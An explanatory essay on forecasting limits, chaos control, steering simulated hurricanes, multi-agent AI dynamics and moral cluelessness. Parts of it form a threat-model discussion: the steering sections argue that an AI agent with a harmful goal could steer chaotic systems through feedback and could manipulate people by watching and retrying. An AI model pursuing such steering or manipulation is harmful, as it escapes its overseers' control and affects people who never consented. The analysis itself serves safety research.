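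Even if an AI can solve the equation for a forecast that accounts for its own effect, it still has to learn how much people respond to an announcement. That response is a causal effect, which AI systems predict less reliably than events. To estimate it, the AI needs past announcements that varied for reasons unrelated to the risk itself. Otherwise, it may mistake the effect of hot weather for the effect of a warning.

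There may also be more than one self-consistent forecast. Rummens and Cuypers describe a fatalist who does whatever is forecast, so that any forecast comes true. More realistically, if a forecast that a bank is safe keeps depositors calm, and a forecast that it will fail makes them withdraw their money, either forecast can be accurate. An AI cannot choose between them by predicting better, because its announcement determines the outcome.

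An accurate forecast does not always produce the best results. In the first grid example, announcing a 100 percent risk would reduce the true risk to 20 percent, but people who heard such warnings every day would soon stop believing them. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a review of the field, mentions a model in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust in the forecaster, which changes how they respond to later predictions.

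*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) explains why retraining might settle even if a model strongly influences its target. Hardt assumes that some part of the target, perhaps a small one, does not depend on the model. Suppose a song's rating is one-tenth its quality and nine-tenths whatever a music site last predicted. If the quality is 7 and the site first predicts 3, the rating will be 3.4. If the site then predicts 3.4, the next rating will be 3.76. The gap shrinks by a tenth each time, so the predictions approach 7. Real listeners may behave less predictably. In the Music Lab experiment, the same songs ended up with very different ranks in separate groups of listeners.

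### Exact rules without a general forecast

Forecasting can fail even when a system doesn't react to the forecaster. One example is a plane divided by straight lines into a few regions, each with a simple rule for moving a point, such as "double the first coordinate, halve the second and add one to both". A point starts somewhere on the plane and moves repeatedly, each time following the rule for the region it is in. As *Undecidable problems* (2012) explains, the physicist Cristopher Moore proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide, for every such set of rules and every starting point, whether the point will ever land exactly on the origin.

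The proof uses the moving point to simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The symbols to the left of the machine's current position can serve as the digits of one coordinate, and those to the right as the digits of the other. When the machine moves along the tape, a digit passes from one coordinate to the other, which requires little more than multiplying one and dividing the other. Predicting where the point will go is therefore equivalent to predicting what the program will do.

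Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. His proof uses a hypothetical program that runs the supposed predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted. *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (2012) points out the resemblance to MacKay's argument, in which a person hears a prediction and defies it.

Undecidability differs from chaos because knowing the starting state exactly does not remove it. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) gives one of Moore's examples, a particle moving through a three-dimensional landscape of forces, whose long-run behaviour can be unpredictable even with that knowledge. Mathematicians have since found the same property in idealized frictionless fluids. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) defines this property precisely: the path from a certain starting point enters a certain region if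 and only if a given program stops.

These results concern worst cases, so they limit an agent planning for the real world less than they might seem to. No method works for every starting point, but a method can still work for nearly all the ones that matter, just as programmers can tell that most of their programs will stop. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026) examines how common such computing power is among the logistic maps, a standard family of simple chaotic systems that differ in one number. It concludes that universal computation arising from the dynamics is "a zero-measure phenomenon", which means that a number picked at random has zero probability of producing it.

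The results also concern questions with no time limit. No method can decide in every case whether the point will ever reach the origin, but carrying out a million steps is enough to find out whether it does so within a million steps. Similarly, in some imaginary world it might be undecidable whether an action will ever cause a flood, but a long enough calculation could determine whether it will cause one within ten years. Moore's moving point also needs coordinates with unlimited digits, and in a real fluid thermal noise would soon overwrite the later digits.

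In practice, speed limits what an agent can forecast. If a program scrambles a long number a billion times, using a method with no known shortcut, an agent needs a faster computer than the one running the program to find the final number first. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, an early version of Wolpert's work, proves that nobody can build a computer that correctly predicts every aspect of every physical system before it happens. If the scrambling is thorough, though, any agent can say at once that the last digit has about a 10 percent chance of being a seven.

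Odds are not always easy to calculate. *On the algorithmic descriptive complexity of attractors in topological dynamics* (2023) cites a proof by Rojas and Yampolsky that a simple dynamical system can have typical long-run statistics that no computer can calculate. The proof shows that such systems exist in mathematics, but it gives no reason to think that rainfall or traffic is one of them.

### Learners that never settle

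Other agents make forecasting harder when they learn from what the forecaster does. In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by repetition. Each player chooses rock, paper and scissors with certain probabilities and adjusts them according to

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (payoff of move i − average payoff)

where xᵢ is the probability of playing move i. A player whose opponent favours scissors will gradually play more rock, the opponent will respond with more paper, and so on.

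Game theory usually predicts a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, that means playing each move a third of the time. But the learners circle around this equilibrium without reaching it. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) explains that when one player's gain is the other's loss, the equations have a conserved quantity, as those for orbiting planets do, so the players' strategies do not spiral in towards the equilibrium. When Sato and colleagues changed the payoffs for ties slightly in favour of one player, some of the paths became chaotic.

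The overall pattern of play can remain predictable. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) fitted a model to a chaotic version of this game and compared where the real and modelled paths crossed a chosen slice through the space of strategies. The two patterns were almost indistinguishable.

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) randomly generated two-player games with many possible moves. Some pairs of learners settled on fixed strategies and others cycled, but over a wide range of conditions the learning became chaotic. The chaos could involve so many dimensions that Galla and Farmer call the behaviour "essentially random". In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) found that for complicated games, the range of conditions in which learning settles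 shrinks to zero as the number of players grows.

Random payoffs are the weakest premise in these two studies, because people use traffic lights, contracts and posted prices to make many real interactions easy to learn. The learning rules are also simple. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even when two players had only two moves each, and it raises the question of whether such rules represent how real players learn. Small changes to the rules can matter a great deal. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) added random mistakes to learning and found that these mistakes could suppress chaos and bring the players to equilibrium, although chaos remained possible.

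### Capable agents on every side

If all the agents in a system become more capable, each has better tools for forecasting the others but is also harder to forecast. Wolpert's second theorem shows that they cannot all succeed completely, however intelligent they are. If we ask Bob, "Is Alice thinking yes?" and at the same moment ask Alice, "Is Bob thinking something other than yes?", Bob is right only if both are thinking the same answer, in which case Alice is wrong.

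The theorem is much weaker for forecasters who accept a small chance of error. Wolpert shows that two devices can both be right almost all the time if the combinations of questions they cannot both answer correctly are rare enough, and he calls the theorem "barely true" in that setting. A stronger limit applies if each device faces one of two questions, chosen independently and with equal probability. On a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than guessing, the product of their accuracies cannot exceed ¼. Each might score ½, for example, by answering one question perfectly and guessing at the other.

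Competition gives agents a reason to be unpredictable. A predictable rock-paper-scissors player will lose, and investors who spot a reliable pattern in share prices tend to trade on it until it disappears. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* cites a 1988 study in which more sophisticated learning could lead to chaos. But perfect rock-paper-scissors players would be at equilibrium, playing rock a third of the time in an unpredictable order. In that game, greater capability on both sides makes the sequence of moves harder to forecast but the frequency of each move easier. Agents with shared aims have reasons to be predictable to one another, so their capability may make both easier to forecast.

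Experiments with groups of AI agents are beginning to test this. One source of unpredictability, rounding error, is already familiar from AI weather models. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) finds that rounding errors can greatly change a language model's output for some inputs but have no effect for others. If the agents read one another's messages, such a change could spread through the group, so two runs from the same starting point might diverge.

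Some group failures are still easy to foresee in general terms. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five AI agents share a server. Each does its job better by requesting more computing power, but if their requests exceed a threshold, the server cuts everyone's share. An observer who knows that rule can foresee the danger without predicting any single request.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that identical agents given the same input choose with the same probabilities, and so fail to spread themselves across the available resources. Suppose 100 agents must choose between two servers that can each handle 50 jobs. If every agent is equally likely to pick either server, chance imbalances will leave about 4 jobs undone. If all of them have read that the first server has improved and choose it with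 a probability of 90 percent, about 90 will choose it and about 40 jobs will go undone. This loss is predictable because the agents are so alike. In the experiment, giving each agent in a group a different number in its prompt helped the group complete more jobs, but giving them all the same number did not.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) tests the effect of greater sophistication on AI agents competing for a scarce resource. More sophisticated populations did better or worse depending on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents. An operator can know that ratio before releasing any agents, even if nobody can predict what each of them will do.

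## Whether an agent can steer what it cannot forecast

An agent usually forecasts to achieve a goal, such as keeping a server room cool. If chaos rules out exact long-range forecasts, it might also seem to rule out any plan that depends on a chaotic system, however capable the agent.

### The argument from chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue for something close to this. By a superintelligence they mean an agent with unlimited thinking ability, memory and computing power that still obeys the laws of physics. Their argument has five steps:

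1. No agent can measure the state of a physical system exactly. Instruments have finite precision, and thermal noise and quantum effects add uncertainty at small scales.
2. In a chaotic system these uncertainties grow exponentially, so even a large gain in precision extends a forecast only slightly.
3. After a limited time, therefore, no agent can predict what in particular the system will do.
4. Agents plan by predicting what will follow from their actions.
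5. So wherever a chaotic system matters to a plan, extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

Heninger and Johnson accept that intelligence is still of some use in a chaotic system, partly because the system's long-run statistics are often predictable. They add that in some systems these statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) draws a stronger conclusion from a one-line formula:

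next x = x² − 1.9

If a forecaster knows the initial value of x to within a ten-billionth, the forecast lasts 49 steps. A measurement a million times more precise extends it to 74 steps, only 1.5 times as far. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be barely better than people at predicting and planning. But a small advantage in foresight can matter a great deal in a competition. The paper notes that a machine that could predict share prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading.

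### Planning without long forecasts

The first three steps are sound, but the fourth overstates how much a planner must be able to predict. People cannot predict the weather a month ahead either, and they still build roofs, store grain and run airlines. A commenter in the online discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that people cope with weather largely by preparing for whatever comes. Anyone arguing that a superintelligence would plan little better than people do would have to show that people have already found most of the predictable patterns in the world, and chaos theory does not show this. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) itself notes that people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable.

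Pinball, the example behind much of this debate, also has highly skilled players. According to Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, professionals mostly keep the ball away from the disks, where its path is chaotic. They catch it with the flippers, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers.

In the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the essayist Gwern replies that this concedes the point. Heninger's calculation limits how many bounces anyone can predict, but not the score. Gwern and Heninger agree about how professionals play, so they disagree only about which limit matters. If an agent's task forces it to send the ball between the disks, skill can improve its results only a little. If it can choose another route to the same goal, skill may help much more. Gwern gives the example of hurricane damage. A government could reduce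 the damage without predicting or steering any hurricane, by changing taxes and insurance decades ahead so that fewer people live on the coast.

### Feedback

An agent can also steer through a chaotic system if it keeps correcting its course. Suppose a pinball machine had a camera that measured the ball's path to a tenth of a millimetre, and magnets under the board that could nudge the ball once per bounce. Each bounce multiplies an error by about 5, so an error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to about half a millimetre by the next bounce. The magnets then correct all but a tenth of a millimetre of it, and the cycle repeats. The ball can stay on course for a thousand bounces instead of about three, with the machine forecasting only one bounce at a time.

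AI Impacts gives two conditions for controlling a chaotic system by cancelling disturbances. The controller must be able to apply the same kind of influence as the disturbances, and it must act faster than the Lyapunov time, which is roughly how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e. Gwern adds that fast control, good prediction and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. The hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds, but fairly simple controllers can hold it because they are so fast.

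AI Impacts argues that nobody could control a human brain completely, because errors in predicting some brain processes grow in less than a second and may begin with the motion of atoms. Heninger and Johnson suggest that this could make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. But a manipulator seldom needs to control every thought. Someone trying to win a vote or make a sale cares about one broad outcome, and can watch how the other person reacts and try again.

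### How to control chaos with small nudges

Physicists worked out a general method in 1990. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, start from the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits. These are repeating paths that the system would follow forever if it were exactly on one, but that it soon leaves after the slightest disturbance. The method makes one of these orbits stable:

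1. Record the system for a while and look for places where it almost repeats itself, which reveal the unstable orbits. Choose the orbit with the most useful behaviour.
2. Measure how quickly the system moves away from that orbit, and how the orbit shifts when an adjustable setting, such as a voltage, changes slightly.
3. Wait. A chaotic system wanders over its whole attractor, so it will eventually pass close to the chosen orbit.
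4. When it does, change the setting by just enough that the system's own motion carries it towards the orbit.
5. Measure again on the next pass, and repeat.

The controller can do all this from measurements, without knowing the system's equations. Experimenters used the method on a physical system within the year.

One example is the formula x² − 1.9, which turns each x into the next. If x is about −0.966, the next x is the same. But if x is off by a small amount d, the next x is off by about −1.93d, so the error nearly doubles and changes sign. Suppose an agent can change each new x by at most 0.01. It waits until x happens to fall within 0.005 of −0.966, which typically takes several hundred steps. It then adds 1.93d to the next x, which cancels the error almost exactly.

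From then on, the agent can keep x within about 0.002 of its target indefinitely, even if its measurements are accurate only to a thousandth. A forecast based on such measurements would fail after 10 to 20 steps without the nudges, but with them the agent can predict x a million steps ahead, because it will still be making corrections.

Smaller nudges mean a longer wait for the system to come close to the chosen orbit. For Ott and colleagues' test system, their formula implies that halving the largest permitted nudge makes the average wait about 2.3 times as long. The control still works under small random disturbances, but an occasional large one can knock the system off the orbit, and it then wanders chaotically until it comes close again. The agent can also choose only orbits that the system already has.

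Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can help a controller. Small nudges can make a chaotic system adopt any of many different behaviours, but they only slightly change the behaviour of a system that already repeats itself.

### Steering simulated weather

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to stop Lorenz's three-variable model from crossing between the two wings of its attractor. They treated one run of the model as the real world and gave the controller only noisy measurements of it, every 8 time steps. The controller made three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current state. If any crossed to the other wing, it used the difference between a forecast that crossed and one that stayed to choose the direction of a tiny nudge.

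Nudges of 0.05, about 3.5 percent of the typical measurement error, kept the model on one wing for 8,000 steps, or roughly 107 loops, in 39 of 40 trials. Nudges ten times as large worked in only 21 of 40, and nudges in random directions didn't work. The controller also needed to forecast far enough ahead. Forecasts about four loops long worked well, but those shorter than about two and a half loops rarely did, because they often ended before the next crossing. According to RIKEN (2026), the Japanese research institute where Miyoshi works, his later theory implies that control becomes much easier to maintain once the system follows the desired scenario.

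Attempts to control real storms have been less successful. In 1961 an aircraft flew into Hurricane Esther to seed its clouds with silver iodide, and the American programme that followed, Project Stormfury, ran until the early 1980s without confirming that seeding weakens hurricanes. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) describes a current Japanese programme that aims to find ways to reduce heavy rainfall by 2050.

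Researchers have had more success in simulations. In *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues used a weather model to calculate small changes that would alter a hurricane's course. But in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) object that earlier studies of storm control compared runs with and without the intervention, as though the controller could perfectly forecast how the storm would develop if left alone.

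Sawada and colleagues instead gave their controller noisy observations and imperfect one-hour forecasts of a simulated cyclone. Every hour for three days, it chose where within 500 km of the storm's centre to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. The cyclone weakened in five of six versions of the experiment, and the exception was the version with the smallest interventions. At any one time the controller might need to treat less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the ocean.

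Nobody could do this today. The controller removed as much vapour as a 25 to 50 percent cut in evaporation from the sea below would. A chemical film on the water might achieve that in ideal conditions, but crews would have to keep moving it, and Sawada and colleagues say that its environmental side effects need study. The simulated controller also had measurements every 10 km, far denser than those available over any real ocean, and its forecasts came from the same model that produced the storm. Sawada and colleagues tested a single idealized cyclone and did not estimate how often the method would succeed.

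### Hurricane Fiona on Sandy's track

In September 2022, Hurricane Fiona travelled north over the Atlantic and struck Nova Scotia. Ten years earlier, Hurricane Sandy had turned sharply west and hit the East Coast of the United States. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, looked for small changes to the weather that would have sent Fiona west to the East Coast as well.

They used the kind of search that Vonich and Hakim had used to extend forecasts, but instead of matching a record of the later weather, they aimed for very low pressure near Sandy's landfall point 48 hours later. The search adjusted the starting state to lower this score:

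score = (pressure measure at that point − target)² + a × (average squared change to the starting state)

The number a sets how heavily the search penalizes large changes. Another term, left out here, suppresses noise. The search ran for 1,000 rounds using the AI model NeuralGCM.

In the resulting forecast, Fiona stayed close to its original track for a day and a half, then swung west towards the coast. Its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals (hPa), where lower means stronger, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 for Sandy. With a penalty on changes ten times as heavy, the storm still reached 950 hPa. Most of the effect came from the weather around the hurricane, particularly a nearby trough (a dip in the jet stream) that merged with the storm. The same method produced Sandy-like endings for four other hurricanes.

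Hakim and Agrawal then made 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size. None produced a storm close to the altered one in position or strength. So an agent that disturbs the air without calculating the effect is very unlikely to send a particular hurricane to a particular city two days later, even if a suitable disturbance exists.

Hakim and Agrawal say their model has a major weakness: it does not resolve the hurricane's core. Its grid boxes are 2.8 degrees wide, or about 300 km, and its unaltered forecast made Fiona much weaker than the real storm, whose pressure was around 930 to 935 hPa. Finer versions of the model moved the altered storm by no more than one grid box, but Hakim and Agrawal have yet to test the result in a detailed physics-based model. They also stress that the result does not show how likely such a storm is. The altered forecast needed a trough about as cold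 as any that nearby weather balloons had recorded at that time of year.

*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (Pu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing physical evidence. For 12 Pacific typhoons, the team used an AI model to find the small changes that would most alter the forecast five days later. They then put those changes into a physics-based model with a 15 km grid, where they also grew faster than random changes. Distant surroundings again mattered more than the storm itself. However, the team looked for the largest possible difference in the forecast, which is easier than producing a chosen track.

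### From a calculated change to a real one

A change to the atmosphere that is small by meteorological standards can take an enormous amount of energy to make. Pu and colleagues limited their change to an average of 0.4 joules per kilogram of air, equivalent to altering the wind by about 0.9 metres per second. They spread it over a region from the equator to 60 degrees north and across 80 degrees of longitude, which contains roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ kg of air. The limit therefore allows about 2 × 10¹⁷ joules, more than half the electricity the world generates in a day. An agent would have to deliver that energy in a precise pattern at many heights at once, whereas making the change in a computer model only requires editing numbers.

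The agent would also need to know the atmosphere's real state before acting. Hakim and Agrawal started from a reanalysis, which meteorologists produce afterwards. When they made random changes without the calculated push, the storm mostly moved forwards or backwards along its track. Measurement errors of that size might therefore not ruin a calculated push, but Hakim and Agrawal did not test this by adding errors to the storm they had pushed.

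A more intelligent agent could find smaller and better-placed changes, and could use feedback to correct them if they were going wrong. It would still need aircraft, ships or other equipment able to act on the right air at the right time. For storms, equipment and measurements seem to limit steering more than any law of physics does.

### Intended and incidental effects

Suppose an agent could weaken a real cyclone as Sawada and colleagues weakened a simulated one. It could predict with some confidence that the central pressure would be near its target three days later. It could not predict where it would be drying the air on the third day, because that would depend on how the storm had developed by then. It also could not predict which storms elsewhere would form or fail to form a month later because of its intervention. Feedback limits the error only in what the agent measures and corrects,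 and the rest of the weather keeps diverging from the baseline.

An AI that cools a data centre, for example, can forecast the temperature of the server room next July to within a degree or so, even though it cannot forecast July's weather, because it will adjust the cooling as the weather changes. But since its fan speeds will depend on that weather, it cannot forecast them hour by hour, or work out how the air they move will affect distant storms.

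The agent can therefore foresee an effect that it aims for and corrects along the way, while the incidental effects of the same actions remain beyond its forecast horizon. For safety, this means that chaos offers little protection against an agent with a harmful goal, as long as the agent can measure its progress and keep intervening. If operators shut the agent down partway, the intended effect becomes unpredictable too, since a chaotic system does not stay on course by itself. (Whether an impact penalty would restrain an agent that used chaos deliberately is a question for later.)

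The asymmetry is much weaker for odds than for exact events. Keeping Lorenz's model on one wing changes its long-run averages, and anyone could predict that in advance. Miyoshi and Sun warn that the chosen wing may be worse in some respects, and that researchers must assess every potential impact before trying to control real weather. Careful control can keep such changes small. *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow* (Farazmand and Sapsis, 2019) describes a controller that acts only when an extreme event is imminent. It changes the extremes but leaves the statistics of the flow's ordinary behaviour almost the same.

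An agent could also make a side effect foreseeable by measuring and correcting it. It would need a way to influence each side effect, and its corrections would have side effects of their own. A much longer forecast horizon, as Vonich and Hakim propose for the atmosphere, would also narrow the gap, because the agent could foresee incidental effects further ahead.

Evidence that intended effects are hard to control would also weaken the claim. In the experiments by Miyoshi and Sun and by Sawada and colleagues, the controller's model matched the simulated world exactly, an advantage no real controller will have. Other agents may also resist. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay points out that opponents with faster feedback can cancel a small push, or make themselves hard to predict by basing their decisions on randomness. Against such opponents, an agent might be unable to foresee even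 the effects it intends.

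## Whether unforeseeable effects can be ignored

An agent that cannot predict the side effects of its actions still has to decide how much weight to give them. People face the same problem, which moral philosophers call cluelessness. Philosophers usually discuss it as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. But Greaves (2016) points out in *Cluelessness* that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so other theories face the problem too.

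### A drop in the ocean

James Lenman published the best-known version of the objection in 2000. Like the earlier example of lifting a finger, it starts from the fact that trivial actions can affect who is born. Greaves gives the example of stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The helper and the old lady then slightly delay or hurry other people, and if one of those people conceives a child that day, a different sperm will almost certainly fertilize the egg. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly an effect of stopping to help.

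MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* describes the foreseeable consequences of such actions as "a drop in the ocean" of the actual ones. If the right action is the one with the best actual consequences, it is nearly impossible to know whether anyone has acted rightly. Lenman's example is the Holocaust, which changed who was born afterwards, with unknowable results. A consequentialist therefore could not tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. Since Hitler obviously did, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

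*The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) estimates that an action has probably changed a conception once it has slightly altered 700,000 days of people's lives. This number seems too high. Eighty years is about 29,000 days, so if people have one child each on average, 29,000 altered days should include about one conception. (Eighty years is also about 700,000 hours, which may be where the number came from.) One drive to the supermarket may not alter that many days at once, but a slight change to someone's day also slightly changes the days that follow, so the total grows over time.

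None of this depends on chaos theory, which MacAskill and Mogensen call "a red herring in this debate". Non-chaotic systems can also be very sensitive to small changes.

### Do the effects fade or cancel out?

The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the effects of an action might become negligible with time. J. J. C. Smart was more confident in 1973, writing that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond". Greaves replies that the number of people whose identity depends on an action grows from one generation to the next. The difference in value between two children's lives will also be far greater than the value of helping one person cross a road. Smart's claim is more accurate about the odds of later events, such as storms, than about which events happen.

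The good and bad effects do not balance exactly, though the idea that they do is more promising. Suppose helping the old lady is worth 1 unit, and the action also has 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. If these effects are independent, their sum will on average be about 80 units away from zero, and helping will turn out better overall in only 50.4 percent of cases. With a million such effects, the average distance is about 800 units, and helping turns out better in 50.04 percent of cases. This kind of sum is a random walk, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects.

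The effects do cancel in expectation. Each one has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so the expected advantage of helping is still 1 unit, however many unforeseeable effects there are. The fan adjustment in the rain example had the same structure. A later essay with the same title as Lenman's, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, calls the move to expected value the obvious response.

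Lenman anticipated this response. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, he argued that a consequentialist could justify choosing by expected value only by showing that it actually produces the best results, and nobody can know that it does. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) replies on statistical grounds that even if single actions are unpredictable, there is good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. The toy example supports this. If people help on 90,000 occasions, each with its own 10,000 independent later effects, the foreseeable benefits add up to 90,000 units. The unforeseeable effects have a standard deviation of only 30,000 units, so helping has the better overall outcome about 99.9 percent of the time.

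### The principle of indifference

The calculation assumed that each unforeseeable effect is equally likely to be good or bad. Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities if the evidence favours none of them. In its general form, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf where every cover is a single colour. The chance of red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one fifth if they are red, blue, green, yellow and black, even though the evidence is the same.

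Greaves needs only a restricted version. It compares two stories that are identical except that the actions have changed places:

- Helping the old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, and not helping doesn't.
- Not helping leads to the extra dictator, and helping doesn't.

For every way the helper's delay could produce a dictator, there is an equally plausible way that not being delayed could produce one. Greaves argues that the two stories should therefore have equal probability. This requires only that the chance of a dictator be the same whichever action the person chooses, not that it be 50 percent, so it avoids the trouble with the book covers.

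Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction on the principle of indifference in general. But rejecting all reasoning based on the principle would also undermine medicine, since researchers interpreting a drug trial usually start by assuming an even treatment of the possibilities. Mason (2004) similarly argues in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* that nobody can defend the principle independently, but that practical rationality would collapse without it.

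Park's point about re-rolling the dice adds a physical argument for chaotic systems. If Park is right, the odds are equal because of how the atmosphere behaves, not merely because the forecaster is ignorant.

### When the reasons conflict

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think one action would systematically have better unforeseen consequences, other reasons to think the alternative would, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

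The main example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect people from malaria. Charity evaluators have fairly good data on how many deaths of young children the nets prevent. But preventing deaths also affects the size of the population, because the children who survive may have children of their own and because lower child mortality changes how many children families choose to have. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Governments may also provide less health care if foreign donors pay for it. These indirect effects could easily be larger than the benefit to the children the nets protect.

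Suppose the child's survival is worth 1 unit, and the indirect effects are worth either +5 or −5. If q is the probability that they are good, the expected value of preventing the death is

1 + 5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 4

At q = 0.5 the expected value is 1, the same as if the nets had no indirect effects. But nothing justifies setting q at 0.5, because the arguments that the world has too many people are quite different from the arguments that it has too few. If the evidence supports any value of q from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value could be anywhere from −1 to 3, and the evaluator cannot say whether the nets do good overall.

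Greaves suggests representing this state of mind with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. A sceptic could reply that a rational person should settle on a best estimate of q and act on it, and Greaves allows that this may be correct. Greaves also notes that everyday choices, such as which job to take or whether to have children, have the same structure, and that most people make them without much distress.

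*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The distinction is hard to apply to whole actions. Helping an old lady across the road has the symmetrical effect of changing which people are born later, but it may also have the asymmetrical effect of encouraging onlookers to help others. The distinction works better when applied to the individual effects of an action.

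### The Paralysis Argument

Cancelling works for someone who counts harms and benefits equally. Most people do not. They think it wrong to drive over one person on a narrow path in order to rescue five others from drowning. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who holds this view faces a worse problem than the consequentialist does. Their argument has seven premises:

1. Almost everything people do causes many unforeseeable harms and benefits, mostly by changing who is born.
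2. They have no more reason to expect a particular harm or benefit if they act than if they keep still.
3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm.
4. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons for providing an equal benefit.
5. Reasons for providing a benefit are not much stronger, if at all, than reasons for allowing someone to receive it.
6. When outcomes are uncertain, people should weight each reason by its probability and add up the results.
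7. The unforeseeable effects are so numerous that they outweigh the foreseeable ones.

It follows that people should do as little as possible. *The Paralysis Argument*, the version published in 2021, calls this conclusion absurd and uses it to argue that something is wrong with the moral views that lead to it.

Suppose that 1,000 unforeseeable deaths and 1,000 unforeseeable rescues will occur whatever a woman does today. If she drives to the shops, she causes them. If she sits still at home, she only allows them. Suppose also that causing a death counts ten times as much as allowing one or preventing one. Then the totals, measured in lives, are

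driving: −10 × 1,000 + 1,000 = −9,000

sitting still: −1,000 + 1,000 = 0

To be justified, the shopping trip would have to be worth more than 9,000 lives. A consequentialist gives every death and every rescue the same weight, so they sum to zero in both cases and don't count against the trip.

The argument depends on the premise about benefits. If rescues she causes also counted ten times as much as rescues she allows, driving would score zero too. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this weighting with the example of someone who can use a vial of medicine to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five. Saving the one would count as 10 and allowing the five to be saved as 5, yet almost everyone would give up the vial.

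### How strong must the asymmetry be?

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* objects that MacAskill and Mogensen never show that harms matter so much more than benefits that ordinary actions are wrong. Having a child also causes countless unforeseeable harms, but most philosophers who believe in special duties not to harm think it is permissible. The essay adds that the benefits of an ordinary action may greatly outnumber its harms.

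This objection is weaker than it looks. If there were 10,000 rescues instead of 1,000, driving would score 0, but sitting still would score 9,000 because the woman would be allowing the same rescues, so the gap would stay the same. Even if causing a death counted only 1.1 times as much as allowing one, the trip would still have to be worth 100 lives. The philosophers' views about having children are not strong evidence either, because that debate is mostly about the child's own life, not unforeseeable harm to strangers.

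### Does an unforeseeable harm count as something a person does?

A more serious reply is that the woman does not do these harms in the relevant sense. Lenman thought people should ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foreseeable" could mean. If it means "above a certain probability", someone could press a button and ignore the risk that it would kill a million people, as long as that risk was slightly below the threshold.

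They also argue that a long and mysterious chain of causes is no excuse. Suppose a magician's box contains millions of hidden mechanisms, and everyone knows that pressing a button on top will somehow kill the man in the middle of the front row. Whoever presses it kills him. However, both buttons make a death more likely, whereas driving to the shops does not make any particular person more likely to die. The examples show that people must not ignore small probabilities or complicated causes, but they don't show that people must worry about effects that leave the odds unchanged.

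A commenter on *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* bases a reply on this difference. In one sense, an action causes everything that later depends on it, but in a narrower sense, it causes an event only if it makes that kind of event more likely. People who blame carbon emissions for floods in Lisbon mean the narrower sense, since any change to the past would have altered which days it rained. If the duty not to do harm covers only causing in the narrower sense, it allows the woman to drive to the shops.

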